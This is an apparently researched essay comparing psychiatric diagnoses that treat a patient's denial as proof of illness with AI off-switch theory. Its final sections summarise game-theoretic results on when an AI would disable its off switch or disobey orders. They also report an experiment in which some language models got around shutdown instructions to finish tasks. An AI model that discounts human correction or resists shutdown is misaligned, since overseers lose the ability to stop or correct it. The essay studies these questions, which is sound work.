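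Whichever figure is right, most of the Kremlin's opponents go to prison instead. Political Prisoners Memorial's *Barometer of Repression* (2026) lists 5,567 people deprived of liberty in politically motivated cases at the end of June 2026, including Ukrainian prisoners of war. Memorial's 57 would be about 1% of them. The historian Alexey Makarov estimates that Soviet courts in the 1970s sent one in six people charged under the main political articles for compulsory treatment. He thinks the figure for defendants in political cases today is about one in ten, although court records suggest one in 24.

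People who have looked into these cases disagree about whether the Soviet system has returned. The UN's special rapporteur on Russia, Mariana Katzarova, told journalists in September 2025 that punitive psychiatry "has returned as a tool against anti-war voices", as Reuters' *Russia revives Soviet-era tactics to quash dissent, says UN expert* (2025) reports. Two researchers from the human rights project APUS, who spent two years studying compulsory treatment, told Meduza that the Soviet system has not returned. In the cases they studied, doctors worked from defendants' existing medical histories and did not invent diagnoses. One thought that orders for compulsory treatment might be increasing only because political prosecutions were. The researchers could not get into the wards or see the patients' files.

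A person's medical history can still be used against them. One man charged with spreading falsehoods about the army had been diagnosed with schizophrenia in 2005 and had controlled it with medication. Doctors nevertheless declared him mentally incompetent and recommended committing him. He did have schizophrenia, but that doesn't mean his opinion of the war was a symptom of it.

Some Russian doctors still treat activism as a symptom. Olga Kuzmina tied herself to a tree in a Moscow park to protest against a construction project. She refused to speak to the doctors who examined her, and within a few days they diagnosed schizotypal personality disorder. Her records include the phrase "tendency towards litigiousness and remonstration". The psychiatrist Vladimir Mendelevich calls this diagnosis the modern equivalent of sluggish schizophrenia. However, doctors in other countries also diagnose schizotypal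 disorder, so the examiners did not need a Soviet category.

In other cases, doctors have found the person sane. Investigators sent Olga Suvorova, a campaigner in Krasnoyarsk, to a psychiatrist after charging her with falsely accusing a policeman of assault. The psychiatrist wrote that she was "fixated on her desire to help others" and that she "categorically denied" the charges. There was some reason to examine her, since she had cut her arm in front of a court in 2021, but a hospital kept her for three weeks and found no disorder. The same hospital found nothing wrong with Yekaterina Fatyanova, who had published an anti-war article in a small newspaper. A court then sentenced Fatyanova to two years of forced labour.

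A patient's denial matters much more once a court has ordered treatment. Lawyers told Safonova that patients must admit they are ill and "reflect critically on their actions" to get out. One of the lawyers, Roman Kachanov, said that doctors ask patients whether they support the war and tell those who oppose it, "That means you haven't recovered yet". APUS found that people who challenge a finding of insanity risk having the appeal used as further evidence of it. Relatives who ask for a second opinion have met the same response.

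These accounts come from one side, but a court ruling supports them. Viktoria Petrova, who was charged with spreading "knowingly false information" about the army, said that hospital staff tied her to a bed and injected her with drugs that left her barely able to speak for two days. In August 2024 a St Petersburg court moved her to outpatient treatment. According to a rights group, the court cited her improved mental state and said she had "developed a critical attitude towards the disease and the crime committed", thus counting remorse for an anti-war statement as part of her recovery.

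Petrova's lawyer had also argued, unsuccessfully, that the case was contradictory, because a person who did not understand what she was doing could not have knowingly spread false information. None of the lawyers Safonova interviewed in 2024 knew of any political prisoner who had been fully discharged from a psychiatric hospital in the previous two years. Publicity and complaints had at least improved Petrova's conditions.

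Courts sometimes keep people in more restrictive psychiatric hospitals than their doctors recommend. Alexander Gabyshev, who calls himself a shaman, set out for Moscow in 2019 to "expel Putin" from the Kremlin. Doctors at his hospital first recommended moving him to a less restrictive one in 2022, but the courts kept refusing. Another activist, Igor Gorlanov, won compensation for a hospital stay in 2019 that a court found unlawful. According to his lawyer, his earlier hospitalization made it easier for experts in a later case to conclude that he was insane.

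### Gustl Mollath

Gustl Mollath restored vintage cars in Nuremberg. His wife worked for HypoVereinsbank, a large Bavarian bank, and he accused her and her colleagues of helping clients move untaxed money to Switzerland. He wrote to the bank in 2002, and its internal auditors investigated. In March 2003 they reported that some of his accusations were vague, but that he plainly had inside knowledge and all the claims they could check were correct. The bank did not publish these findings. When Mollath filed a criminal complaint that December, prosecutors decided not to investigate.

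By then he was facing trial himself. His wife said he had beaten and choked her in 2001, and prosecutors later accused him of slashing the tyres of people he blamed for his troubles. He refused to let a psychiatrist examine him. The head of a forensic hospital in Bayreuth kept him under observation for several weeks in 2005 and diagnosed delusions about the illicit money. In August 2006 the regional court of Nuremberg-Fürth found that he had committed the offences, acquitted him on grounds of mental illness, and ordered him into a psychiatric hospital as a danger to the public.

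The judges accepted that banks might have made the kind of money transfers Mollath alleged. They thought his delusion lay in connecting almost everyone he dealt with to the scandal, including a psychiatrist assigned to examine him. This argument is more careful than critics of the case usually admit, since someone can be right about a crime at a bank and still be deluded about who is part of it. But the judges had neither the auditors' report nor any investigation of how far the scheme extended.

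Mollath's denial helped to keep him in hospital, although it was not the original basis for the diagnosis. He insisted that he was well and refused treatment, and the hospital took this as a lack of insight. Courts extended his confinement year after year. In 2007 a psychiatrist who talked to him at length for a separate guardianship case found no sign of psychosis, but Mollath remained confined.

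Journalists made the audit public in November 2012, and the outcry pushed the Bavarian government to seek a new trial for Mollath. On 6 August 2013 a higher court ordered a retrial on grounds unrelated to banking. The medical certificate describing his wife's injuries appeared to come from a doctor who had not examined her. The doctor's son, who worked in the practice, had examined her instead. Mollath left the hospital that day, after more than seven years in confinement. Weeks later, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that judges had not given adequate reasons for prolonging his confinement in 2011.

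The retrial ended in Regensburg in August 2014. The judges were convinced that he had injured his wife in 2001, but acquitted him because they could not rule out that he had been mentally ill at the time. They found the other charges unproven and saw no grounds for confining him. The courts had held him for years because of a delusion that nobody had properly established, though the finding about his wife means he was not simply an innocent whistle-blower whom a bank had silenced.

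Germany's independent courts and free press eventually corrected the mistake, which Soviet institutions could not have done for Grigorenko. But the correction depended on a leaked document and a flaw in an unrelated certificate.

### Calling a claim a delusion without checking it

Psychologists call this mistake the *Martha Mitchell effect*, after the wife of Richard Nixon's attorney general. In 1972 she told reporters that people around the president were involved in crimes. Nixon's aides spread the story that she was unstable, but the Watergate investigations later showed that much of what she had said was true.

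The DSM-5 defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. By that definition, a psychiatrist who calls a belief a delusion needs some conflicting evidence, and in Mollath's case the best evidence available supported part of what he said. A true belief can still be delusional if someone holds it for mad reasons. The textbook example is a man whose wife really does have a lover, but who is certain of it because of the way a stranger parked a car. But a doctor who argues this has to examine the man's reasons, and pointing out how unlikely the accusation sounds doesn't do that.

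Checking an accusation can help a great deal in judging whether the accuser is deluded. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people make detailed accusations of fraud at a bank and ten of them are deluded. Auditors confirm the details for 60 of the 90 who are not deluded and for one of the ten who are. If they confirm a person's story, the chance that he is deluded falls from 10% to under 2%. If they can't, it rises to about 23%, which justifies further investigation but not detention.

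Psychiatrists have no power to search a bank's files, and some accusations, such as one about a secret service, may be impossible to check. A psychiatrist who cannot check an accusation can tell the court that her diagnosis depends on a claim nobody has investigated, and the court can then ask someone to investigate it. In Mollath's case, the bank had already investigated more than three years before the judges committed him.

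## Court rulings on patients who reject their diagnosis

In many cases, the court accepts that the patient is ill and has to decide whether he can still refuse treatment. In ordinary medicine, a patient with decision-making capacity can refuse any treatment, even one that would save his life. Judges disagree about whether someone who rejects his diagnosis can have that capacity.

### Understanding and appreciation

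Suppose a doctor has diagnosed a man with schizophrenia and offered him an antipsychotic drug. Doctors usually test his capacity in four parts:

- *Understanding*: he can explain what schizophrenia is and what the drug does.
- *Appreciation*: he can see how this information might apply to him.
- *Reasoning*: he can weigh the drug's benefits against its side effects.
- *Expressing a choice*: he can tell the doctor what he has decided.

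A man who is certain he isn't ill may be able to describe schizophrenia accurately and explain why someone with it might take medication. He has trouble with appreciation, because he doesn't think any of this applies to him. In *Insight into “Insight”*, Aftab argues that a psychotic patient's lack of insight also impairs his understanding and reasoning, but that doctors could describe all these problems without the word "insight".

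If the test for appreciation requires patients to accept their diagnosis, a healthy person who has been misdiagnosed also fails it when he truthfully says he is not ill.

Labovich (2025), in *Complexities of competency and informed consent*, explains that American states differ on whether patients must recognise their illness to be competent to make treatment decisions. Idaho requires only a rudimentary understanding of the decision and its risks, while Alaska requires patients to appreciate that they have an impairment if the evidence indicates one. In 1994 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled that a man with schizophrenia who could not recognise his illness was competent to refuse medication, because state law required him to understand only the treatment. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld forced medication for a man with schizophrenia, partly because he did not understand that he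 had the illness.

### Starson v. Swayze

The best-known ruling is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Starson v. Swayze* (2003). Scott Starson, an electrical engineer with no formal training in physics, had published a paper on anti-gravity with a Stanford physicist. Physicists let him call himself "Professor". He had been in and out of psychiatric hospitals since 1985, usually with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. In 1998 the police charged him with making death threats. A court found him not criminally responsible because of mental disorder, and a review board ordered him detained for twelve months.

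Starson's doctors proposed antipsychotics and mood stabilisers, but he refused them. He said every drug he had tried had dulled his thinking and stopped his work, and that being normal "would be worse than death for me". The doctors found him incapable of making the decision, and he applied to Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board, which reviews such findings.

In January 1999 a panel of a psychiatrist, a lawyer and a member of the public agreed with the doctors. They wrote that the patient's denial of illness was "almost total". They reasoned that unless he acknowledged a disorder, he could not relate what the doctors told him to his own case, and so could not appreciate the consequences of accepting or refusing treatment. They largely discounted letters from friends and colleagues who thought he was capable.

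Two lower courts overturned that decision, and the Supreme Court agreed by six to three. Justice Major wrote for the majority that a patient need not accept the diagnosis, call his condition an illness, describe it in negative terms or agree with the doctor about its cause. But if the evidence shows that he has a mental condition, he must be able to recognise that it may be affecting him. A man who hears voices could attribute them to grief and still have capacity, but he would lack it if his condition left him unable to recognise that he was hearing anything unusual.

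The majority thought Starson had acknowledged enough to meet this standard. He had told the board, "I certainly have exhibited the symptoms of these labels that you give." He also said that he needed therapy and would stay in hospital for it even if he were free to go. One of his doctors had inferred from his remark "Only you people say I have an illness" that he was unaware of his condition, but the remark shows only that he rejected the word "illness".

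The majority added that the legal test is whether a patient is *able* to appreciate the consequences, so when he fails to appreciate them, a board must find out why. The board had faulted Starson for not seeing that refusing treatment might prolong his detention, but neither psychiatrist had discussed this with him, and no one at the hearing had asked whether he understood that he might get worse.

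Chief Justice McLachlin, dissenting, accepted almost all of this as law. She agreed that disagreeing with a diagnosis is not evidence of incapacity, but she thought the board could reasonably have found more than disagreement. Starson claimed to communicate with extraterrestrials, insisted that medication had no benefits, and cut off his doctors when they tried to discuss it. She thought asking him about deterioration would have been pointless because he denied that his condition harmed him.

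McLachlin was right that a doctor cannot assess how a patient weighs information if the patient refuses to discuss it. But predicting his answer is a poor substitute for asking him, especially when the prediction rests on the denial in dispute. The majority's weakest claim is that there was no evidence the drugs were likely to help. *Treatment Delayed* (Solomon, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2008) reports that a court had ordered treatment for Starson in 1998 because he was unfit to stand trial, and that he responded well enough to become fit. It also cites his mother, who said he had written his scientific papers only while on medication.

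Starson won the right to refuse the drugs but stayed in hospital, because another board considered him a danger to the public. He came to believe that if he ate or drank too much, someone would torture a son he did not actually have. By February 2005 he was emaciated and close to kidney failure. His psychiatrist again found him incapable, and this time the board's decision led to treatment. His mother consented for him, and injections began in May. By August he had improved dramatically, and in 2007 he received permission to live outside the hospital, but he was back in hospital twice within a year. His medication stopped in May 2008, after he asked for a new hearing on his capacity, and by September he was in secure custody again.

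This history shows how much refusing treatment can harm a capable person. It doesn't prove that he lacked capacity in 1999, since a person can have capacity one year and lose it later.

### Insight and capacity in England

Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain makes him unable to understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate his decision. The Court of Protection's *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025) concerns what counts as relevant information.

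CT, a man in his fifties, had injured his head at twelve and had lived on the streets for long periods. He was in hospital, and professionals disagreed about whether he could decide where to live and what care to accept. Five of the nine assessments put before the first judge found that he lacked capacity, and three found that he had it. In the ninth, two doctors and a social work manager examined him together, and the doctors disagreed with the manager.

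The first judge held that CT lacked capacity. He had added an item to the list of things CT needed to weigh, namely that CT had mental impairments and that these affected his decisions. On appeal, Mrs Justice Theis ruled that this was circular. CT's lawyer had set out the circle, which runs as follows:

1. To have capacity, CT must be able to weigh the effect of his mental impairments.
2. He cannot weigh it.
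3. The reason he cannot is that he has mental impairments.
4. So he lacks capacity.

This argument would apply to almost anyone with a mental impairment who disputed its effects. Theis held that insight into one's impairment is not part of the legal test. An assessor should first ask whether the person can make the decision, and look for a cause only if they can't. CT, for example, was refusing care for incontinence, and his skin was being damaged. An assessor could ask whether he was able to weigh that damage without asking him to accept a diagnosis.

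Some evidence also suggested that CT understood his situation better than the first judge had acknowledged. He had at first wanted to return to the streets, but later told an assessor, "I can't do anything without help." Theis sent the case back to the first judge to decide what should happen next, and did not rule that CT had capacity.

Lack of insight can still matter under her ruling, but an assessor who relies on it must record what they mean by it and how it affects the person's ability to decide. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* discusses the case alongside a 2024 Court of Appeal ruling about patients who don't believe what doctors tell them. The appeal judges held that disbelief does not settle whether a patient has capacity. However, if there is an objectively verifiable medical consensus about what treatment would do, a patient who rejects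 that consensus may be unable to understand or weigh the information. This reasoning works best where doctors can demonstrate the facts to an outsider, as they can with the blood sugar of someone who denies having diabetes.

### A proposal to define incapacity by lasting denial

Labovich, an American attorney, wants the law to go further than Alaska's. Under her model statute, published in *CNS Spectrums*, a competent person must appreciate that he has a mental illness, if the evidence indicates one. Denial would count as evidence of incapacity when it results from anosognosia, and the statute lists conditions for deciding when it does. The Treatment Advocacy Center summarises one of them as requiring explanations that are "objectively false", but the statute's own phrase is "alternative absurd explanations". A judge could find an explanation absurd without investigating whether it is false.

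| Condition for treating denial as anosognosia | Would a well person with a wrong diagnosis meet it? | What could test it without using his refusal |
|---|---|---|
| It has lasted at least six months | Yes, unless he gives in | Nothing, because it only measures how long he has refused |
| It does not change when others present evidence | Yes, if the evidence is only his doctors' opinion | Evidence that outsiders can examine, such as a scan or a recording of him |
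| He offers absurd explanations to show that he is not ill | Seldom, though a true story can sound absurd | An enquiry into the explanation |
| A doctor testifies that the denial is a symptom | Yes, if that doctor has misdiagnosed him | An examination by someone who does not know the first doctor's conclusion |

Most of the evidence comes from the explanations patients give. Suppose, with invented figures, that among people who reject their diagnosis, 60% of those who are ill and 2% of those who are well give an absurd explanation that turns out to be false. An ill person is then 30 times as likely as a well person to give such an explanation. If the court considers only whether an explanation sounds absurd, perhaps 20% of well people would meet the test, and the ratio would fall to 3. Mollath's story about the bank might have sounded absurd to a judge who had not seen the auditors' report.

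The legal scholar Elyn Saks, whom Labovich cites, proposes a narrower test that is easier to check. She would find a patient incompetent if he denied an obvious symptom such as insomnia, which a nurse can confirm. She would also find a patient incompetent if he blamed his symptoms on evil spirits. This is riskier, because many sane people belong to communities that believe in spirits.

Labovich acknowledges the danger of confining people for unpopular ideas. She answers the objection that treatment overrides patients by arguing that when anosognosia controls a patient's refusal, the refusal comes from the disease rather than from him, and treatment may restore his ability to choose. This is a serious argument for treating someone when other evidence has established his illness and unawareness, but it can't help establish either. Her statute also requires a new assessment within a year, but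 a well person who still denied being ill would by then have a longer record of denial to count against him.

### Patients who go untreated

Many clinicians think the greater danger is that cautious courts will abandon people who are very ill. Psychiatric Times (2026) illustrates this with "Jared", a homeless man with schizophrenia who "knows" he is not ill, misses his appointments until the clinic closes his case, and eventually commits murder. His story doesn't show how often the system fails in this way.

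Solomon and colleagues, who include a law professor and psychiatrists, cite better evidence from a study of two Ontario hospitals in the 1990s, where patients made 334 applications to review findings of incapacity. Review boards overturned the finding in five cases (1.5%). Patients who did not appeal to the courts waited an average of 25 days for treatment after refusing it. Fifteen patients did appeal. Judges upheld the finding of incapacity in all eight appeals they decided, and the eleven patients who were eventually treated waited an average of 253 days. Another patient left hospital against medical advice and killed himself shortly afterwards.

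The 1.5% figure might mean that the doctors were nearly always right, or that the boards nearly always trusted them. The second possibility needs ruling out because Starson's board preferred the psychiatrists' views to those of people who had known him for years.

Solomon and colleagues also followed six Ontario patients, including Starson, whose cases reached the courts between 1990 and 2005. Edwin Sevels had spent 404 days in seclusion when a judge reluctantly refused to let doctors medicate him, because he had reportedly refused such drugs while competent. Ontario law gave great weight to such earlier refusals, much as a self-binding directive gives weight to an earlier request. Sevels later seriously injured a staff member. After 65 months in detention he received treatment, improved rapidly, and eventually moved out of hospital. Two other men, George Reid and Kenneth Gallagher, also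 deteriorated for years without medication and improved with it. Paul Conway largely avoided antipsychotics and had been in detention for over 25 years.

A court found Maria Neto capable of making her own treatment decisions, although she denied that she had bipolar disorder. In 2003 she told doctors that her family was trying to destroy her, and at one point she believed she was the Queen of Portugal. But she accepted that she was different from other people and that lithium steadied her. She objected to antipsychotics because of bad experiences with them, and the court found that her delusions had nothing to do with this objection. By the time of the ruling, she had taken lithium for a time and left hospital without having to stay on antipsychotics.

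These six cases cannot show what usually happens when doctors respect a refusal, since most involved people ill enough to be detained for years. But they make it hard to argue that a long delay is harmless. Much of the delay came from the appeals process, which could be changed without treating disagreement as a sign of incapacity. Solomon and colleagues recommend letting doctors treat a patient during his continuing appeal once the board has confirmed his incapacity, as Nova Scotia generally does. Under this rule, a patient who won his appeal would already have taken drugs he was entitled to refuse.

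The Treatment Advocacy Center estimates that up to 25% of psychiatric inpatients may lack the capacity to make medical decisions. That is well below most estimates of the share of people with schizophrenia who lack insight. The figures cover different groups, but they suggest that many people who lack insight can still make decisions about their treatment.

### Second opinions, reasons, deadlines and appeals

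Aftab notes that the law in many places requires an independent clinician to agree before doctors can treat someone by force. A second opinion helps most when the second clinician might disagree. In CT's case, another doctor's opinion would probably have added less than a social worker's, because the two professions approached the question differently. Theis praised the social workers' assessments for setting out, step by step, the decision, the information CT needed and his ability to use it.

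Written reasons let outsiders check whether a conclusion depends on the refusal itself. The Supreme Court could compare the board's phrase "almost total" with the transcript of what Starson had said. If the board had recorded only that he lacked insight, the judges would have had much less to check.

In Ontario, a doctor who finds a psychiatric patient incapable must notify the patient in writing, and a rights adviser must offer help in applying for a review and finding a lawyer. At the review, the doctor must prove that the patient is incapable. The board must normally begin its hearing within seven days of the application, decide by the day after the hearing ends, and give reasons within two business days if anyone asks. These deadlines protect patients from waiting months for a hearing or, if they are incapable, for treatment.

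The courts had no comparable deadline. Starson's appeals took more than four years, and the judges still disagreed about a question that someone could have asked him at the first hearing.

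## AI systems that discount a human correction

A doctor who wants to treat a patient against his will usually has to persuade someone else that the patient can't decide for himself, but an AI system that could disable its own off switch would not need anyone's agreement to override people. Researchers have used simple mathematical games to work out when a system that is trying to help people would still have reason to ignore them.

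### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants what is best for one person but does not know exactly what she wants. It has an action in mind, worth some amount *U* to her, which may be positive or negative. She knows *U*, and the robot has only an estimate. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch. The result is worth *U*.
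- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot scores whatever the person scores, so it should wait whenever waiting gives her more on average:

incentive to wait = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E is the average over the values of *U* that the robot considers possible, and π(*U*) is the chance that she lets an action worth *U* go ahead.

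Theorem 1 of "The Off-Switch Game" covers a robot that can wait for a rational person to allow its action or switch it off. She allows every action that is good for her and stops every bad one, so the robot never loses by waiting. It gains if it thinks the action could turn out either way, even if it is nearly sure that the action is good. But her choice has to depend on whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

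Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of *U*, the human's utility. The human can't tell it anything new, so waiting for her decision is best only if she is perfectly rational. If she might make a mistake, the robot does better to decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

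The toddler is an easy case because anyone can tell how old she is without considering whether she wants to press the button. The robot needs some other way to estimate how often an adult is wrong.

### How much error it takes

Suppose a machine gives its plan a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the people it serves and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. If the machine waits for approval from someone who always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10, or 9.

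Now suppose she judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

This falls below 7 once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. The limit depends heavily on how sure the machine is of its plan:

| Machine's estimate that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
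|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain of its plan will ignore anyone it considers even slightly fallible.

Under Bayes' rule, the effect of an order to stop depends on the machine's estimate of how often people are wrong. If the estimate is 10%, the order raises the probability that the plan is bad from 10% to 50%. Going ahead would then be worth −5 on average, so the machine should stop. If the estimate is 30%, the same order raises the probability only to about 21%, and going ahead still seems to be worth almost 4. The machine's estimate works like a diagnosis of the person objecting, because it determines how much her objection will count before she makes it.

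If an AI system assumes that people are wrong more than half the time, a human objection makes it more confident in its plan. At an assumed error rate of 60%, an order to stop raises its confidence from 90% to 93%. This resembles a self-sealing diagnosis, but a consistent system would also have to become less confident when people approved, falling to about 86%, which an engineer could test.

The machine also has to estimate how often people are wrong. Suppose people have reviewed 100 of its earlier plans and stopped 20, of which ten were bad and ten were good. The 80 they allowed were all good, so they were wrong 10% of the time. But the machine had rated all 100 plans as probably good. If it judges their decisions by its own ratings, it will count all 20 objections as mistakes, put the error rate at 20%, and stop waiting for people's decisions. An interviewer who scores a patient's insight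 against her own view of his illness can make the same mistake. To avoid it, someone has to establish how the plans turned out, or would have turned out, without relying on the machine's ratings.

### Cautious and careless supervisors

People may be better at recognising good plans than bad ones, or the reverse, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for this. In its version of the game, the robot's best move depends on five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, the chance that the person recognises a good plan, and the chance that they recognise a bad one.

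Their method can compare two possible supervisors for the plan above, which is worth 9 − 2, or 7, if the machine acts without waiting. A cautious supervisor stops every bad plan but also a quarter of the good ones. Waiting for her is worth 0.75 × 9, or 6.75, so the machine acts without her. A careless supervisor approves every good plan and 80% of the bad ones. Waiting for him is worth 9 − 0.8 × 2, or 7.4, so the machine waits.

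This is correct by the machine's own figures, in which bad plans are rare. But suppose the machine is overconfident and half of its plans are bad. Waiting for the cautious supervisor would then be worth 3.75, while waiting for the careless one would lose 3, so the machine has ignored the supervisor who could have protected people from its mistake.

### People who only seem irrational

A machine may also treat someone as irrational because it lacks information about what she values. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, infers from them what the person wants, and decides each time whether to obey. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot does better by sometimes disobeying, and its long-run gain from doing so is larger when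 the person is less rational.

That result assumes that the robot's model includes the kinds of things people can want. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of what mattered to the person obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that followed every order.

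The Serbsky doctor who asked Grigorenko what he could have lacked on 800 roubles a month may have made this mistake. A general who gives up his salary for a cause will look irrational to someone whose model of people includes salaries but not conscience.

Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect such gaps. The robot begins by obeying a fixed number of orders, and for each one it works out whether it would have agreed if that order had been its first. A robot that looks for the preferences that best explain an order should nearly always agree with a first order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were. It treats frequent disagreement as evidence against its own model, but the Moscow commission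 apparently never treated Grigorenko's disagreement that way.

This kind of robot has another advantage. Milli and colleagues proved that, if people's mistakes are random and become rarer as more is at stake, it acts the same however irrational it thinks people are. Overestimating human error therefore can't make it less obedient.

However, human mistakes may not be random. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained AI assistants with eight models of human behaviour and tested them on helping simulated people build structures. The assistants trained with models of people as rational, or as rational with random slips, did worst.

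People can also change their minds without having made a mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who has to choose between two options that she can't compare. Developers of language models often make people pick the better of two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers may pick the first today and the second tomorrow, and a machine that assumes she has a definite preference will treat the change as irrational. It would then have less reason to defer to her on other matters. Benavoli and colleagues want machines to allow for people who have no preference between two options, so that such changes wouldn't count against them.

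### When the fault is in the machine

In the off-switch game, the robot may be unsure what people want, but it is right about which possibilities to consider. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if a programmer has made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns what a person wants from what she does.)

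In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what a person wants. The person knows which value is correct, but the machine considers both equally likely. There is also a 10% chance that the programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which would make the machine value the risky option at either 2 or 54. Both are higher than 1, so a machine with this error takes the risky option whatever the person orders.

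An order to shut down doesn't help. The machine can learn from her orders which of its two possibilities is real, but it has no way to learn that the 54 should be −50. It resembles the stroke patient more than his doctor in this respect, because the fault affects the thing it would need to notice the fault.

Carey then supposes that the programmer has hard-coded the machine to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The person orders the safe option. She gets 1 if the machine is sound and obeys, and 0 if it is faulty and disobeys, because she then shuts it down. Her average payoff is 0.9. Without the hard-coded stop, her average payoff would be negative whatever she did, because of the 5% chance of losing 50.

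The hard-coded stop works only if the human gets a chance to use it. A faulty machine will avoid the point where the human could press the button if it can find a route around it. The programmer could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then the machine would shut itself down even when nothing was wrong.

Theorem 1 is true, but its guarantee applies only to a machine whose other parts already work. An off switch is most useful when everything else has failed, including the machine's understanding of why someone might want to press it. Carey therefore argues for a switch that depends on one small, carefully checked piece of code.

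### When the machine knows more

A machine may have a good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person if it has information she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that helps a user delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant has information about which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

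| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, even though the user makes no mistakes.

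But they would do better still if the assistant told her which code it had. She could then run it only when it matched her computer, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, the person can make every decision without any loss. Partial measures are less reliable, since giving the person more information or letting the two exchange only short messages can make the assistant defer less under the best policy.

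A machine may also fail to ask because it expects an unhelpful answer. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The operator can't see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, which makes the job worth 49 on average, so she would approve it. Asking her costs 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If she knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it. (Tong's robot cannot cancel the job itself, as a real one presumably could.)

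### Putting the stop order first

Some researchers prefer that a machine's deference not depend on its opinion of people. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives a machine five goals in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi weights them so that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait, and proves that in a single decision such a machine always waits, however often it expects people to be wrong. Benavoli and colleagues similarly give an instruction to shut down strict priority over everything else.

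In the worked case, waiting for someone who is wrong 30% of the time is worth 5.7, and acting at once is worth 7, so waiting loses 1.3. But those figures assume the machine's 90% confidence is accurate. If the true chance that the plan is good is 50%, acting at once loses 5 on average, while waiting for the same person gains 0.5. Designers don't know how overconfident the machine will be when they choose the rule, which is a good reason to accept the smaller loss from waiting.

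Nayebi also shows that a machine can obey perfectly and still do harm, for instance if people approve bad plans. His proof that people benefit rests on two assumptions that fail in the case of the toddler in the car: that people stop the machine whenever stopping looks better given what they know, and that shutting it down is not itself harmful on average.

To handle such cases, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) asks for machines that do not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, which could exclude requests from toddlers. A lot depends on how designers specify those circumstances. A car can check a passenger's age without considering what she is asking for. But if the rule covers only requests from people who are thinking clearly, the machine again has to diagnose the person making the request, and it may take the request itself as a sign that she isn't thinking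 clearly.

The alternative is to rely on the machine's uncertainty, as in the original game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot too unsure of what people want is not much use to them, and that a robot able to learn what they want in some other way may disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI agents usually treat their goals as settled, in which case Theorem 1 would offer little protection. It also mentions a rival view that rewarding deference in training could make it a stable habit.

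### Models that doubted the date

Language models sometimes resist an order to stop. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a model works through a series of tasks and learns that it will be shut down when it starts the next one. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around the shutdown instruction to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, than when it was in the user's message. The models may have just been trying to complete the tasks, so this does not show that they thought the person was mistaken.

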